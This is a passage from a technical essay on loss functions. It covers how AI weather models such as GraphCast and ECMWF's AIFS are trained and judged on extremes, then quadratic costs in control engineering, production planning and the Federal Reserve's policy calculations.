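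They then continued training the public version of GraphCast with the new loss. This took about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a similar model from scratch takes about a GPU-year. They took the original model's effective resolution to be about 1,250 km, the wavelength at which its five-day forecasts for 2022 had lost a quarter of the natural energy. They put the retrained model's effective resolution at 160 km, but by a different criterion. The retrained model never lost energy at fine scales in the same way, so they used the wavelength at which it began to show too much.

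The original GraphCast underestimated the intensity of tropical cyclones between June and September 2022, more so at longer range. The retrained model was about as accurate on intensity as the analysis data it learned from, which are slightly too weak. The two models had the same errors in storm position. Five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its actual position, but only the retrained model forecast a strong hurricane.

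The effect on ordinary scores was smaller. A single realistic forecast usually has a higher squared error than a damped one, so Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and scored them together. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a set of forecasts is from the outcome and adjusts for their spread. The retrained model scored better than the original for most variables, while the error of the average forecast barely changed. Short-range precipitation forecasts got worse, probably because rain is patchy and never negative, so it doesn't resemble a sum of waves.

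Some of the improvement came from the extra training. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard test variable, the five-day CRPS fell from 84.3 to 80.5 with the new loss, but the same extra training reduced it to 82.1 with ordinary squared error and to 80.6 with absolute error. Neither alternative removed the blurring at fine scales, so the case for the new loss rests mainly on its more realistic storms. The usual scores hardly measure that realism, and Subich and colleagues warn forecasters against "confusing what's easy to calculate with what's truly important".

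### The European centre's two models

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physics-based system that AI developers set out to beat, and it now runs two AI models as well. AIFS Single, which gives one forecast, went into operation in February 2025. Its developers trained the original version on squared error. AIFS ENS followed later that year and gives an ensemble of 51 forecasts that show the range of possible weather. Its developers trained it on CRPS.

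For an ensemble of M forecasts x₁, …, x_M and an outcome y, the score is

CRPS = (1/M) Σ|xⱼ − y| − (1/2M²) ΣΣ|xⱼ − xₖ|.

The first sum gives the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The double sum gives half the average distance between forecasts over all pairs, including each forecast with itself. An ensemble of one has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error. Like log loss, CRPS is a proper scoring rule.

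In the storm example, suppose half the ensemble puts a full storm in cell A and the other half puts it in cell B. In each cell, half the forecasts are 10 and half are 0. Their average distance from the outcome is 5 either way, and subtracting half the average distance between forecasts, which is 2.5, gives a CRPS of 2.5 per cell and 5 in total. If every forecast shows the half-strength storm instead, the average distance from the outcome is still 5 but there is no spread to subtract, so the total is 10. CRPS therefore favours an ensemble of sharp storms in different places over the blurred storm that squared error favoured.

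Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) describe in *AIFS-CRPS* how they trained the model behind AIFS ENS. They feed it random noise along with the weather data, so that each run produces a different forecast. To reduce computation, they trained the high-resolution version with only two forecasts at a time, using a version of CRPS that corrects for the small ensemble. The AIFS trained on squared error lost detail as it forecast further ahead, while the CRPS-trained forecasts showed no visible blurring after ten days.

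Lang and Magnusson (2025) report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that AIFS ENS outperforms ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by up to 25% on some measures. It does worse on wind near the ground when compared with weather station observations, and on temperature at the 100-hectopascal level, high in the atmosphere. The training loss may contribute to the weakness in temperature because it weights each level by its pressure, so an error at 100 hectopascals counts a tenth as much as the same error at 1,000, near sea level.

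Changing the loss did not stop the model from underpredicting extremes. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours in April 2025, both AIFS ENS and the physics-based ensemble forecast too little, and AIFS ENS fell further short. Lang and Magnusson think resolution is a likely factor, since AIFS ENS has a grid spacing of about 30 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model.

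### What CRPS overlooks when it scores each place separately

AIFS ENS originally computed its CRPS loss at each grid point and averaged the results. Suppose half the ensemble now has storms in both cells and the other half has no storm at all. Each cell still has a storm in half the forecasts, so the total CRPS is 5, the same as for the correct ensemble. But exactly one storm is coming, so a power company with a repair crew in each cell would prepare to need both crews or neither when it will need exactly one.

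Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, demonstrated the problem with sine waves. They generated target waves of one length and ensembles of waves of other lengths, all randomly positioned. Point-by-point CRPS gave the same score regardless of the forecasts' wavelength, because every sine wave has the same distribution of heights at a randomly chosen point.

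*AIFS-CRPS* reports that early versions of the weather model added spurious fine detail to fields that should be smooth. This detail spread to larger scales as the forecast went on and made the contour lines wiggly. Point-by-point CRPS did too little to prevent this, whereas squared error had removed too much fine detail. The developers first controlled the spurious detail by removing fine detail from the state that each forecast step starts from.

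Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel changed the loss instead. They smoothed each map, computed CRPS separately for the smoothed map and for the detail that smoothing removed, and added the two values. In the sine-wave test, a three-scale version of this loss identified the right wavelength. In the weather model, a two-scale version brought fine detail closer to the real atmosphere's, while the usual skill scores stayed nearly identical.

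ECMWF adopted the multi-scale loss in version 2 of AIFS ENS, which it introduced on 12 May 2026 along with forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. It upgraded AIFS Single to version 2 on the same day and stopped running its experimental versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two other outside models.

The new loss requires someone to decide how much each scale should count. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel gave their two scales equal weight and expect other tasks may need different weights. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) compared CRPS with scores that treat a whole map, or the neighbourhood of each point, as a single object. They found broadly similar overall skill, though the whole-map score did somewhat worse in the tropics. They also found that every loss that took scale into account made the maps more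 realistic, and they think the largest differences between these losses probably come from how much weight each scale effectively receives. All of these losses still score each variable separately, so none directly measures a combination such as hot days with no wind, which may worry a grid operator.

### Can AI models forecast records?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported a more worrying weakness. They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics forecast. They used ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and the main training data for AI models, to find the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. For 2020, they counted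 162,751 cases of heat beyond these records, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. A single heatwave can account for many cases because each cell and time counts separately.

The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES over all days, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had an "implicit cap" near the most extreme values in their training data. Physical equations have no such cap. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models indispensable for the most extreme events.

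Two studies from October 2026 dispute this reading. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues) point out that all three AI models are trained to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome. Even a perfect forecast of the mean has to fall short on days that turn out to be extreme.

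With optimal damping (σ = ρ), when the true value is y, the forecast averages ρ²y and so falls short by (1 − ρ²)y. At a correlation of 0.9, the shortfall is 0.57 standard deviations when the truth is 3 standard deviations above average, and 0.76 when it is 4 above. The shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme, without any cap. A forecast with realistic variability also falls short, but only by (1 − ρ)y, which is 0.3 and 0.4 in these two cases. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that HRES slightly underpredicted heat and wind records.

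Wessel and colleagues found more direct evidence in the physics-based system. When they averaged its ensemble, the average did much worse on heat records than HRES, whose forecast was higher than the average in more than 80% of these cases. The physics-based model has no training data to limit its forecasts, so averaging alone produced the deficit.

This argument explains why a mean forecast would show the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, but it doesn't prove that the AI models have no cap. It also doesn't explain why the gap they found was largest at short range, where there is little uncertainty to average over and a mean forecast should nearly agree with a single realistic one. Besides measuring average errors, they shifted each model's forecasts up or down by various amounts and counted hits, misses and false alarms. Such a shift should compensate for much of the damping, but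 HRES still did better.

### Testing ensembles instead

If the problem is that the AI models forecast the mean, AI models that forecast a whole distribution should do better. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to struggle too, because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them on land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. One was WeatherNext 2, which Google DeepMind trained on CRPS. The other was WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a weather map. (GenCast's training loss is also squared error, but it measures how well the model removes noise, so the finished forecasts stay sharp.)

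Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. WeatherNext 2 has a slightly better chance of including an extreme because it has 64 members and the physics-based ensemble has 50, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. On 19 July 2022, London's temperature broke the local record and was above every physics-based forecast made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave temperatures near the actual one a substantial probability.

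A simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, fitted to its past errors, reduced its share to 9–16%. By this measure, most of the problem was a fault in the ensemble that weather services already know how to fix. The AI models still did better on proper scores. For heat records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble's Brier score by 24%, while the corrected ensemble improved on it by 14%.

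Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind in 2022, from two to ten days ahead. They used a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record. This score covers every day, so it penalises false alarms as well as missed records. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better on heat and 34–41% better on cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% on heat and 9–17% on cold.

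For heat, the advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew as the threshold rose from the old record to values far beyond it. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems, because much of the improvement came from days without such extremes, when the physics-based ensemble gave them too much probability. At the highest threshold, that ensemble forecast extreme heat about eight times too often, and only 28 cases of such heat occurred. On those cases, WeatherNext 2 had an 18% higher (worse) CRPS than the physics-based ensemble. Avoiding false alarms is a different skill from predicting an unprecedented heatwave. The results for cold are better evidence that AI ensembles can predict unprecedented extremes, because at the highest threshold all four also did better on the extremes that occurred.

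### Wind, reference data and training histories

The strongest remaining evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion comes from wind. Two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on wind records by 16–19%, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At longer range and for more extreme winds, only one of the four AI ensembles kept its advantage throughout. Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 and found that HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records whichever data they used as the truth.

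For temperature, the choice of reference data could reverse the result. No one measures the weather everywhere, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction, such as ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and checked the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against the operational analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked two-day forecasts of the heat and cold records in ERA5 against both reconstructions. All three AI models beat HRES when checked against ERA5, and HRES beat all three when checked against the operational analysis. The choice of reference data probably accounts for much of the gap at short range. Zhang and colleagues had also compared HRES with operational AI models using only the operational analysis, and HRES did better there too, but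 that data is closely tied to its own starting point.

The two reconstructions differ on which records occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use the operational analysis. When measured against ERA5, the AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble in some comparisons. The AI models did better than the ensemble when measured against data from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin than in the main results. Of the station records, 50–52% were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

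The AI models were also trained on data from different periods. The version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021, including the operational analysis, while GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018. A temperature that is unprecedented in one model's training data can therefore have precedents in another's. Because the training data cover the whole globe, a record in one place may also resemble earlier weather somewhere else. Neither study separates the effect of the loss function from the effects of these differences.

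For temperature, the evidence suggests that most of the deficit Zhang and colleagues found came from forecasting the mean, together with the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A more decisive test would be to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the same model and check whether it could still forecast them.

### Misses and false alarms

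Zhang also co-authored a later study that explains much of the disagreement, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers checked single forecasts for 2022 from HRES and three AI models against the operational analysis and scored them in several ways. HRES generally did best when they scored only the records that occurred. When they used a form of squared error that also counts false alarms, all three AI models beat HRES at longer range.

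Their figures for heat imply the following numbers of misses and false alarms for every 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

If all misses are equally bad and all false alarms are equally bad, HRES is better than Aurora only for someone who considers a missed record somewhat more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Neither score uses a ratio like that. One score counts only observed records and ignores false alarms, so a model can do well by forecasting extremes too often. The other, a form of squared error that includes false alarms, penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues note that this may not suit users for whom missing a dangerous event is the worse mistake. Those users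 probably include most warning services.

They also found that the four models contain roughly the same amount of information about coming records, though Pangu-Weather contains somewhat less. The models differ mainly in how often they forecast an extreme. A health service worried about missing heatwaves could therefore probably use Aurora and issue a warning whenever its forecast comes within a degree or two of the record, much as Granger proposed adding a constant to a forecast of the mean.

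## Quadratic costs in automatic control and production planning

Each correction an autopilot makes changes the aircraft's course, and the next correction starts from the result. Engineers who design such systems therefore need a cost function for a whole sequence of actions. The standard choice adds the squared deviation from a target to the squared effort spent reducing it, and sums this over every step. The linear-quadratic regulator is the control rule that minimises this cost for a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control.

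Rudolf Kalman published the modern solution in 1960. Earlier methods did not easily lead to efficient algorithms, particularly for systems with several inputs and outputs (Bernhard and Deschamps, *Kalman on dynamics and control*, 2017). Engineers on the Apollo lunar programme took up Kalman's theory almost at once.

### The smallest regulator

Let x be the deviation from the target and u the correction. Suppose the next deviation is x + u and each step costs x² + ru², where r sets the price of effort. Doubling the initial deviation doubles every later deviation and correction, so it quadruples the total cost. The lowest possible total must therefore equal Px² for some number P, which satisfies

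Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + ru² + P(x + u)²].

Setting the slope to zero gives ru + P(x + u) = 0, so the best correction is u = −Px/(r + P). Substituting this into the equation gives P² = P + r, so P = (1 + √(1 + 4r))/2. Since r + P equals P², the regulator removes a fraction 1/P of the deviation at each step.

| Price of effort (r) | P | Fraction corrected each step | What remains of a deviation of 10 after three steps |
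|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | All | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Half | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3 | A third | 2.96 |
| 12 | 4 | A quarter | 4.22 |

Like squared error in forecasting, this cost penalizes deviations in either direction equally. It treats effort the same way, penalizing a unit of heating as much as a unit of cooling. The response is proportional to the deviation, so the regulator corrects even tiny errors. A technician who had to drive to the site for every adjustment would instead wait until the error was large enough to justify the trip.

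A quadratic cost does not jump at the point where a deviation becomes disastrous. If a tank overflows at 10 cm above its target level, the squared deviation still rises smoothly, from 81 at 9 cm to 121 at 11 cm.

Real systems have many variables, so engineers replace the single number r with two tables of weights, Q for the deviations and R for the controls. The equation for P becomes a matrix equation, called the Riccati equation. A computer can solve it numerically, and the best control is still a fixed linear function of the state.

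### Certainty equivalence

Suppose a random disturbance w, with mean zero and variance s², also moves the system at each step. The next deviation is x + u + w, and its expected square is (x + u)² + s². The correction u affects only the first term, so the best correction is the same as before. The disturbance adds Ps² to the average cost per step, and no choice of u can reduce this. If the disturbance has a forecast mean of m, the regulator acts as if m were certain.

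Herbert Simon proved the certainty equivalence property of quadratic costs in 1956, and Henri Theil extended the result in 1957. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the two-step procedure it allows, which is to plan as if the future were known and then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values. A decision maker with quadratic costs would prefer less uncertainty but acts the same way when there is more. QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence* checks this numerically for a system whose deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step without control. The best correction is about 52% of the deviation whether the standard deviation of the noise is 0 or 3.

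Quadratic costs greatly reduced the computation needed to find the best decisions. Athans (1972), in *The Discrete Time Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Stochastic Control Problem*, explained to economists that dynamic programming, the general method for decisions under uncertainty, needed more fast memory than computers had or would have in the foreseeable future. With quadratic costs, "modest digital computers" were enough. A contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* similarly said that the best strategy for a national economic plan is hard to find in general but very simple to find when preferences are quadratic. Central banks later used the same mathematics to set interest rates.

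But people often do want to act differently when they know less. Suppose an operator chooses a level to aim for in the tank above, and the inflow then raises or lowers the water by 12 cm with equal probability. Aiming at the target minimizes the expected squared error, at 144. An operator who wanted to avoid an overflow would aim 2 cm lower, so that the high outcome only just reached the limit, and this would raise the expected squared error only to 148. If the inflow moved the water by only 3 cm, the operator would have no reason to aim low. This operator would therefore have to forecast the spread as well as the mean, as Granger's forecasters with unequal costs did, whereas the quadratic regulator needs only the mean.

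When costs are not quadratic, treating an uncertain quantity as if it equaled its mean can lead to an action with a much higher cost than the best one. *Certainty equivalence*, a set of online lecture notes, gives small examples in which the cost is almost three times as high.

In 1973 David Jacobson proposed a cost that keeps the squares but makes the best correction depend on the size of the uncertainty, and Peter Whittle later developed the theory. This approach, called risk-sensitive control, minimises (2/θ) log E[exp(θC/2)] rather than the average of the total cost C, where E is the average over outcomes and θ is a positive number. The exponential gives bad outcomes extra weight. In the small regulator with r = 2 and θ = 0.1, if the disturbances are normally distributed, the best correction rises from 50% of the deviation when there is no noise to 58% at a variance of 1, 70% at 2 and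 90% at 3. At a variance of 3.33 or more, the risk-sensitive cost is infinite under every rule.

Hansen and Sargent show that a decision maker who distrusts the model, and prepares for an opponent who chooses the most damaging disturbances within a limit, follows the same rules as one who trusts the model but dislikes risk. Under either interpretation, the small regulator's response remains symmetric and proportional, so it still makes no special allowance for the overflow.

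### The paint factory

Simon developed certainty equivalence for production planning, which he worked on in the 1950s with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The US Navy funded the work. Their test case was a Pittsburgh company's paint factory, which made about 1,500 regular items and supplied 27 warehouses and stores. Each month its managers had to set total production and the size of the workforce without knowing future demand. In *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, the economist Judy Klein quotes the team's memos on why they chose quadratic costs.

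In earlier work on a truck plant for the US Air Force, Simon chose the mathematical technique before the cost function. He wanted to use Laplace transforms, which engineers had used during the war to simplify calculations for automatic control devices. He asked what costs a firm would need to have for this technique to give the best plan, and found that they had to be quadratic. In a 1955 memo about the general method, Simon, Holt and Modigliani described a choice between facing the real situation "in all its complexity" and simplifying it until the solution became easy. They believed that their cost function made the problem much simpler "at a relatively small cost in accuracy".

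Quadratic costs also had an economic justification. Too much stock costs money to store, and too little leads to delayed orders and extra machine set-ups, so the cost curve is U-shaped. A parabola is the simplest curve of that shape. It is usually a good approximation near the minimum, though it can be poor further away.

The resulting rule was easy to use. Calculating its constants took three hours with a desk calculator, and the monthly decision took five minutes. Over six years of the factory's records, the team estimated that the rule would have cut costs by 8.5% a year. This estimate was a reconstruction, and Holt, Modigliani and Muth (1956), in *Derivation of a Linear Decision Rule for Production and Employment*, describe the rule's performance as "hypothetical". Even if the planners overestimated the costs by 100% or underestimated them by 50%, the rule's decisions would cost only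 11% more than decisions based on the right figures.

By 1978, firms had not adopted the linear decision rule. *An Appraisal of the Empirical Performance of the Linear Decision Rule* called it "an implementation failure", with no company reported to be using it. The paper re-examined the original comparison and showed that the factory could have achieved nearly all of the saving by changing only its overall buffer stock. This fits the rule's tolerance of bad data. If costs are fairly flat around the best plan, a rough estimate is good enough, but an elaborate plan also gains little over a simple one that gets the stock level about right.

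Quadratic costs don't fit some factories. Under squared costs, two weeks at half speed are cheaper than one week at full speed and one week idle, so the best plan smooths production. But Hall (1996), in *Non-Convex Costs and Capital Utilization*, studied eleven car assembly plants and found that at those making models with low or medium sales, production varied more than sales, and managers often shut the plant for a week at a time. Keeping an assembly line open has costs that don't shrink with output, so a plant that needs half its capacity may do better to alternate between running and closing.

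### Where the weights come from

Control engineers have been open about using quadratic costs for convenience. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a chapter of Bernard Friedland's textbook *Control System Design*, says that minimising a quadratic cost is "rarely the true design objective". Designers often can't express the true objective mathematically, and when they can, they usually can't solve the resulting problem. The chapter calls the quadratic cost a practical compromise and says the designer "should not feel guilty" about accepting it.

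Friedland also gives a positive reason for using a quadratic cost. A linear rule for a system with four state variables and two controls has eight numbers to set, but specifying how fast the system should settle fixes only four of them, so infinitely many rules meet the specification. A quadratic cost selects one, which gives an engineer a reasonable first design for an unfamiliar system.

The engineer still has to choose the weights. A common starting point is Bryson's rule, which divides each squared variable by the square of its largest acceptable value. If the largest acceptable deviation is 10 and the largest acceptable correction is 5, the cost is x²/100 + u²/25, which leads to the same decisions as x² + 4u². The small regulator then corrects 39% of the deviation at each step. A deviation of 10 produces an acceptable correction of 3.9, but a deviation of 20 produces a correction of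 7.8, which exceeds the limit of 5. Only the ratio of the two limits affects the decisions, and nothing in the formula enforces either limit.

Engineers then simulate the system and adjust the weights. A design that penalises only position errors may move too fast, so the engineer adds a penalty on speed. If the controls require more force than the motors can supply, the engineer raises the weights on effort. Friedland considers it impractical to predict how a given set of weights will affect the system's behaviour, and recommends trying a dozen or more combinations and keeping the one whose response comes closest to the design objectives. The final weights may therefore be a poor guide to how the engineer would trade a centimetre of error for a unit of fuel.

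In 1964 Kalman posed the inverse problem of finding which control rules are optimal for some quadratic cost. In the small regulator, a rule that corrects a fraction k of the deviation is optimal if r = (1 − k)/k². An engineer who settled on 30% by trial and error could therefore say afterwards that the rule minimised x² + 7.8u². Any fraction above zero and up to one is optimal for some weight r on effort. A rule that corrects 150% of the deviation also brings the system to its target, overshooting each time, but it would need a negative weight. Requiring a rule to be optimal for some quadratic cost therefore excludes some behaviour, but it doesn't identify a single set of values.

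Even the exponent in a cost function can be impossible to recover from behaviour. Correcting half the deviation at each step is optimal for the cost x² + 2u², where x is the deviation and u is the correction. Without noise, it is equally optimal for x⁴ + (8/7)u⁴, which penalises large errors far more heavily. With noise, the two costs lead to different rules, because certainty equivalence fails for fourth powers. *Optimal Linear Systems* (Brockett, 1977) identifies the costs with higher even powers that lead to linear rules and shows that such costs are exceptions. For a system in which the control sets the acceleration, every rule that is optimal for a quadratic cost has a damping ratio of at least 0.71, which allows only slight overshoot. With higher powers, the ratio can fall towards 0.5. *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (Casti, 1980) gives general conditions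 under which two different costs lead to the same control rule.

### Doyle's counterexample

A quadratic cost can also bring benefits that its designer did not specify. In continuous time, a regulator that minimizes such a cost and measures every state variable exactly keeps the system stable even if the motors deliver only slightly more than half the force it commands. Kalman's theory guarantees this for every choice of weights in the cost.

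Engineers can rarely measure every variable, so they estimate the missing ones with a Kalman filter and let the regulator act on the estimates. By certainty equivalence, this combination still minimises the expected quadratic cost. In the 1970s it was an open question whether it also guaranteed some safety margin, until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it does not.

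Doyle proved this with a system of only two state variables. If the weight on deviations and the intensity of the noise are both 1, the system becomes unstable when the motor is about 6% stronger than the model assumes. If both are 60, it becomes unstable when the motor is just over 1% stronger. Engineers had often lowered the weight on control effort, or assumed more noise, hoping to make their designs less sensitive to modelling errors. In this example, both changes made the design more sensitive to them.

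The controller minimises an average cost calculated from a model, and the cost contains no term for the possibility that the model is wrong. A cost with fourth powers would also lack such a term, so the problem does not really come from squaring. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design separately. The robust rules that Hansen and Sargent describe go further and build modelling errors into the optimisation itself.

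### Replacing squared error with profit

Refineries and chemical plants mostly use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, a computer plans a sequence of moves over a limited horizon, makes only the first, then measures the plant and plans again. Unlike the simple regulator, MPC can include hard limits on temperature or pressure to mark where deviations become disastrous. Within those limits, it usually minimises squared deviations from a set-point.

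Rawlings (2011), in *Optimizing Process Economic Performance with Model Based Control*, describes the usual arrangement, in which one program calculates the most profitable steady state and a faster one keeps the plant close to it. The faster program has no information about profit. If a disturbance pushes a reactor five degrees above its set-point, the program corrects the deviation just as strongly whether the reactor earns more or less at the higher temperature.

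Even so, this arrangement has been very profitable. Rawlings cites gains of $500–800 million a year from 800 to 1,200 applications in ethylene production as of 2007, and of $30–50 million a year at Eastman Chemical as of 2008. Squared tracking error can work well if the plant has a carefully chosen set-point and spends most of its time near it.

Economic MPC removes the set-point and minimises operating cost directly. In simulations of a wastewater treatment plant, *Learning-based data-enabled economic predictive control with convex optimization for nonlinear systems* (2025) found that its economic controller cut average costs by 15.5–16.3% compared with set-point tracking, depending on the weather. The other economic controllers in the comparison came within 3% of it, so most of the gain came from changing the cost function rather than from the choice of algorithm.

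*Machine learning-based hybrid dynamic modeling and economic predictive control of carbon capture* (2025) simulated equipment that removes carbon dioxide from a ship's exhaust. Economic control reduced the operating cost by 8%, from $0.285 to $0.262 per second. With a less accurate model of the equipment, the cost was $0.273 per second, so the saving was only about half as large. The cost function adds the price of fuel to a tax on emitted carbon dioxide, and the tax is small compared with the fuel bill. The tax rate determines how much weight the controller gives to reducing emissions, so anyone who thinks the tax is too low also has reason to object to the cost function, even though every term in it is in dollars.

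*A Case Study loosely based on the Stanford University Campus* reports that predictive control of Stanford's central heating and cooling plant saved 10–15% more in energy costs than the best team of human operators. This result is encouraging, but it combines the benefit of planning ahead with any benefit from a better cost function, because the comparison was with people rather than with a controller that penalized squared deviations from set-points.

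Engineers who give up squared tracking error also lose an easy proof of stability. The squared cost is lowest at the set-point, so under suitable conditions the planned cost falls at every step until the plant settles there. Profit may be higher away from the best steady state, so a controller that maximizes profit may keep the plant moving. Rawlings and his collaborators proved in 2008 that economic MPC settles if the plant is linear and the cost is convex. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) explains that later researchers extended the result to other plants, but only for combinations of plant and cost that meet a further mathematical condition. A plant manager who wants steady, predictable operation may therefore have a good reason to keep the squared cost.

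## The Federal Reserve's quadratic loss function

Congress has directed the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, to promote maximum employment and stable prices. Its main tool is the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate that the Federal Open Market Committee raises to slow the economy and lowers to encourage spending and hiring. Using one interest rate to influence both unemployment and inflation is a control problem, and the Fed's staff regularly send the committee interest-rate paths that minimise a quadratic loss function.

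Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014), in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*, explain how these calculations work. Their loss function is

L = Σ 0.99ᵗ [(πₜ − 2)² + (uₜ − u*)² + (Δiₜ)²].

Here πₜ is inflation over the four quarters ending in quarter t, uₜ is the unemployment rate, u* is its normal long-run value, and Δiₜ is the change in the federal funds rate since the previous quarter. The sum runs over 20 years, and the factor 0.99 makes a loss ten years away count two thirds as much as the same loss today. The last term reflects a wish to avoid abrupt changes in interest rates.

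### What the formula treats as equal

All three terms have a weight of 1, so a percentage point of inflation matters as much as a percentage point of unemployment. If the normal unemployment rate is 5.6%, unemployment rates of 7.6% and 3.6% both add 4 to the loss each quarter. In a labour force of 170 million, 6.8 million more people are out of work at the higher rate. Inflation rates of 4% and 0% also add 4 each. Brayton and colleagues state this symmetry openly. Because the deviations are squared, one quarter with unemployment two points too high adds as much to the loss as four quarters with unemployment one point too high. The formula contains only national rates, so the loss doesn't depend on who is unemployed, or whether the same people are unemployed all year.

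Brayton and colleagues applied the formula to the outlook of September 2012, using the Fed's large model of the economy, FRB/US. Unemployment was about 8% and inflation about 1.5%. With a normal unemployment rate of 5.6%, the unemployment gap added 5.76 to the quarterly loss and the inflation gap only 0.25, so the optimal plan focused on reducing unemployment. The committee members' projections kept the federal funds rate near zero until early 2015, and the optimal plan kept it there three quarters longer. The plan also let unemployment fall below normal and inflation rise above 2% for a time. A promise of low rates in the future reduces long-term interest rates immediately, which speeds up the recovery. The public has to believe the promise, however, and by 2016 a policymaker with the same loss function would have wanted to break it.

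They then changed the weights one at a time. Raising the weight on unemployment to 10 delayed the first rate rise by another three quarters, while raising the weight on inflation to 10 led to somewhat higher rates. Cutting the weight on rate changes to 0.1 also delayed the first rise by three quarters, but rates then rose faster, and unemployment and inflation changed little. Brayton and colleagues concede that equal weights are not obviously right, and that economists who derive a loss function from people's welfare often get weights that are far from equal. Still, the outlook and the model mattered at least as much as the weights. With the outlook and model of late 2014, the optimal plan raised rates earlier than the members' projections did.

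### Convenience and a common language

Economists have long known that the quadratic is a convenient choice. Henri Theil, who extended Simon's proof of certainty equivalence, wrote in 1966 that there was no particular reason why a loss function should always be quadratic. He called the quadratic a "convenient first approximation" and said that attempts to generalise it often gave "completely unmanageable" results. Chadha and Schellekens (1999) quote this passage in *Monetary policy loss functions* and describe economists' acceptance of the quadratic since the 1950s as uneasy.

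Blinder (1997), in *Distinguished Lecture on Economics in Government*, drew on his time at the Federal Reserve Board to criticise academics' use of quadratic loss functions. Sources disagree about one word of his complaint. *Taking the Fed at its Word* (Shapiro and Wilson, 2021) reports that he attributed the practice to "mathematical convenience", but Chadha and Schellekens quote him as saying "mathematical convention". The first wording suggests that economists use squares because they are easy, and the second that they use them because everyone else does. In both versions he adds that academics do so "without thinking much about their substantive implications", and that the assumption is not innocuous.

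Duarte (2009), in *A Feasible and Objective Concept of Optimal Monetary Policy*, considers this history incomplete. In the 1960s, economists were arguing about which instrument a central bank should use to steer the economy. Duarte argues that the quadratic loss gave them problems they could solve and an objective way to discuss which policy was optimal. An earlier version, *A Feasible and Objective Concept of Optimality*, also examines how groups that included Simon and Modigliani used quadratic losses in management problems. It concludes that ease of solution was an important reason for the popularity of these losses, but not the only one.

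The two explanations fit together. Economists can use a shared formula to compare policies only if they can all calculate with it, and in the 1960s they could have done so with few other formulas. The agreement Duarte describes was also about how to define the best policy, not about whether the public minded high and low unemployment equally.

### When the shape matters

At the Bank of England, Chadha and Schellekens took up Blinder's challenge in a paper subtitled "two cheers for the quadratic". In their model, part of any deviation of inflation from its average carries over into the next period, a higher interest rate reduces inflation, and a random shock arrives after the central bank acts. They replaced the quadratic loss with one that rises exponentially on both sides of the target. This did not change the best interest rate, much as in Sherman's result for forecasts.

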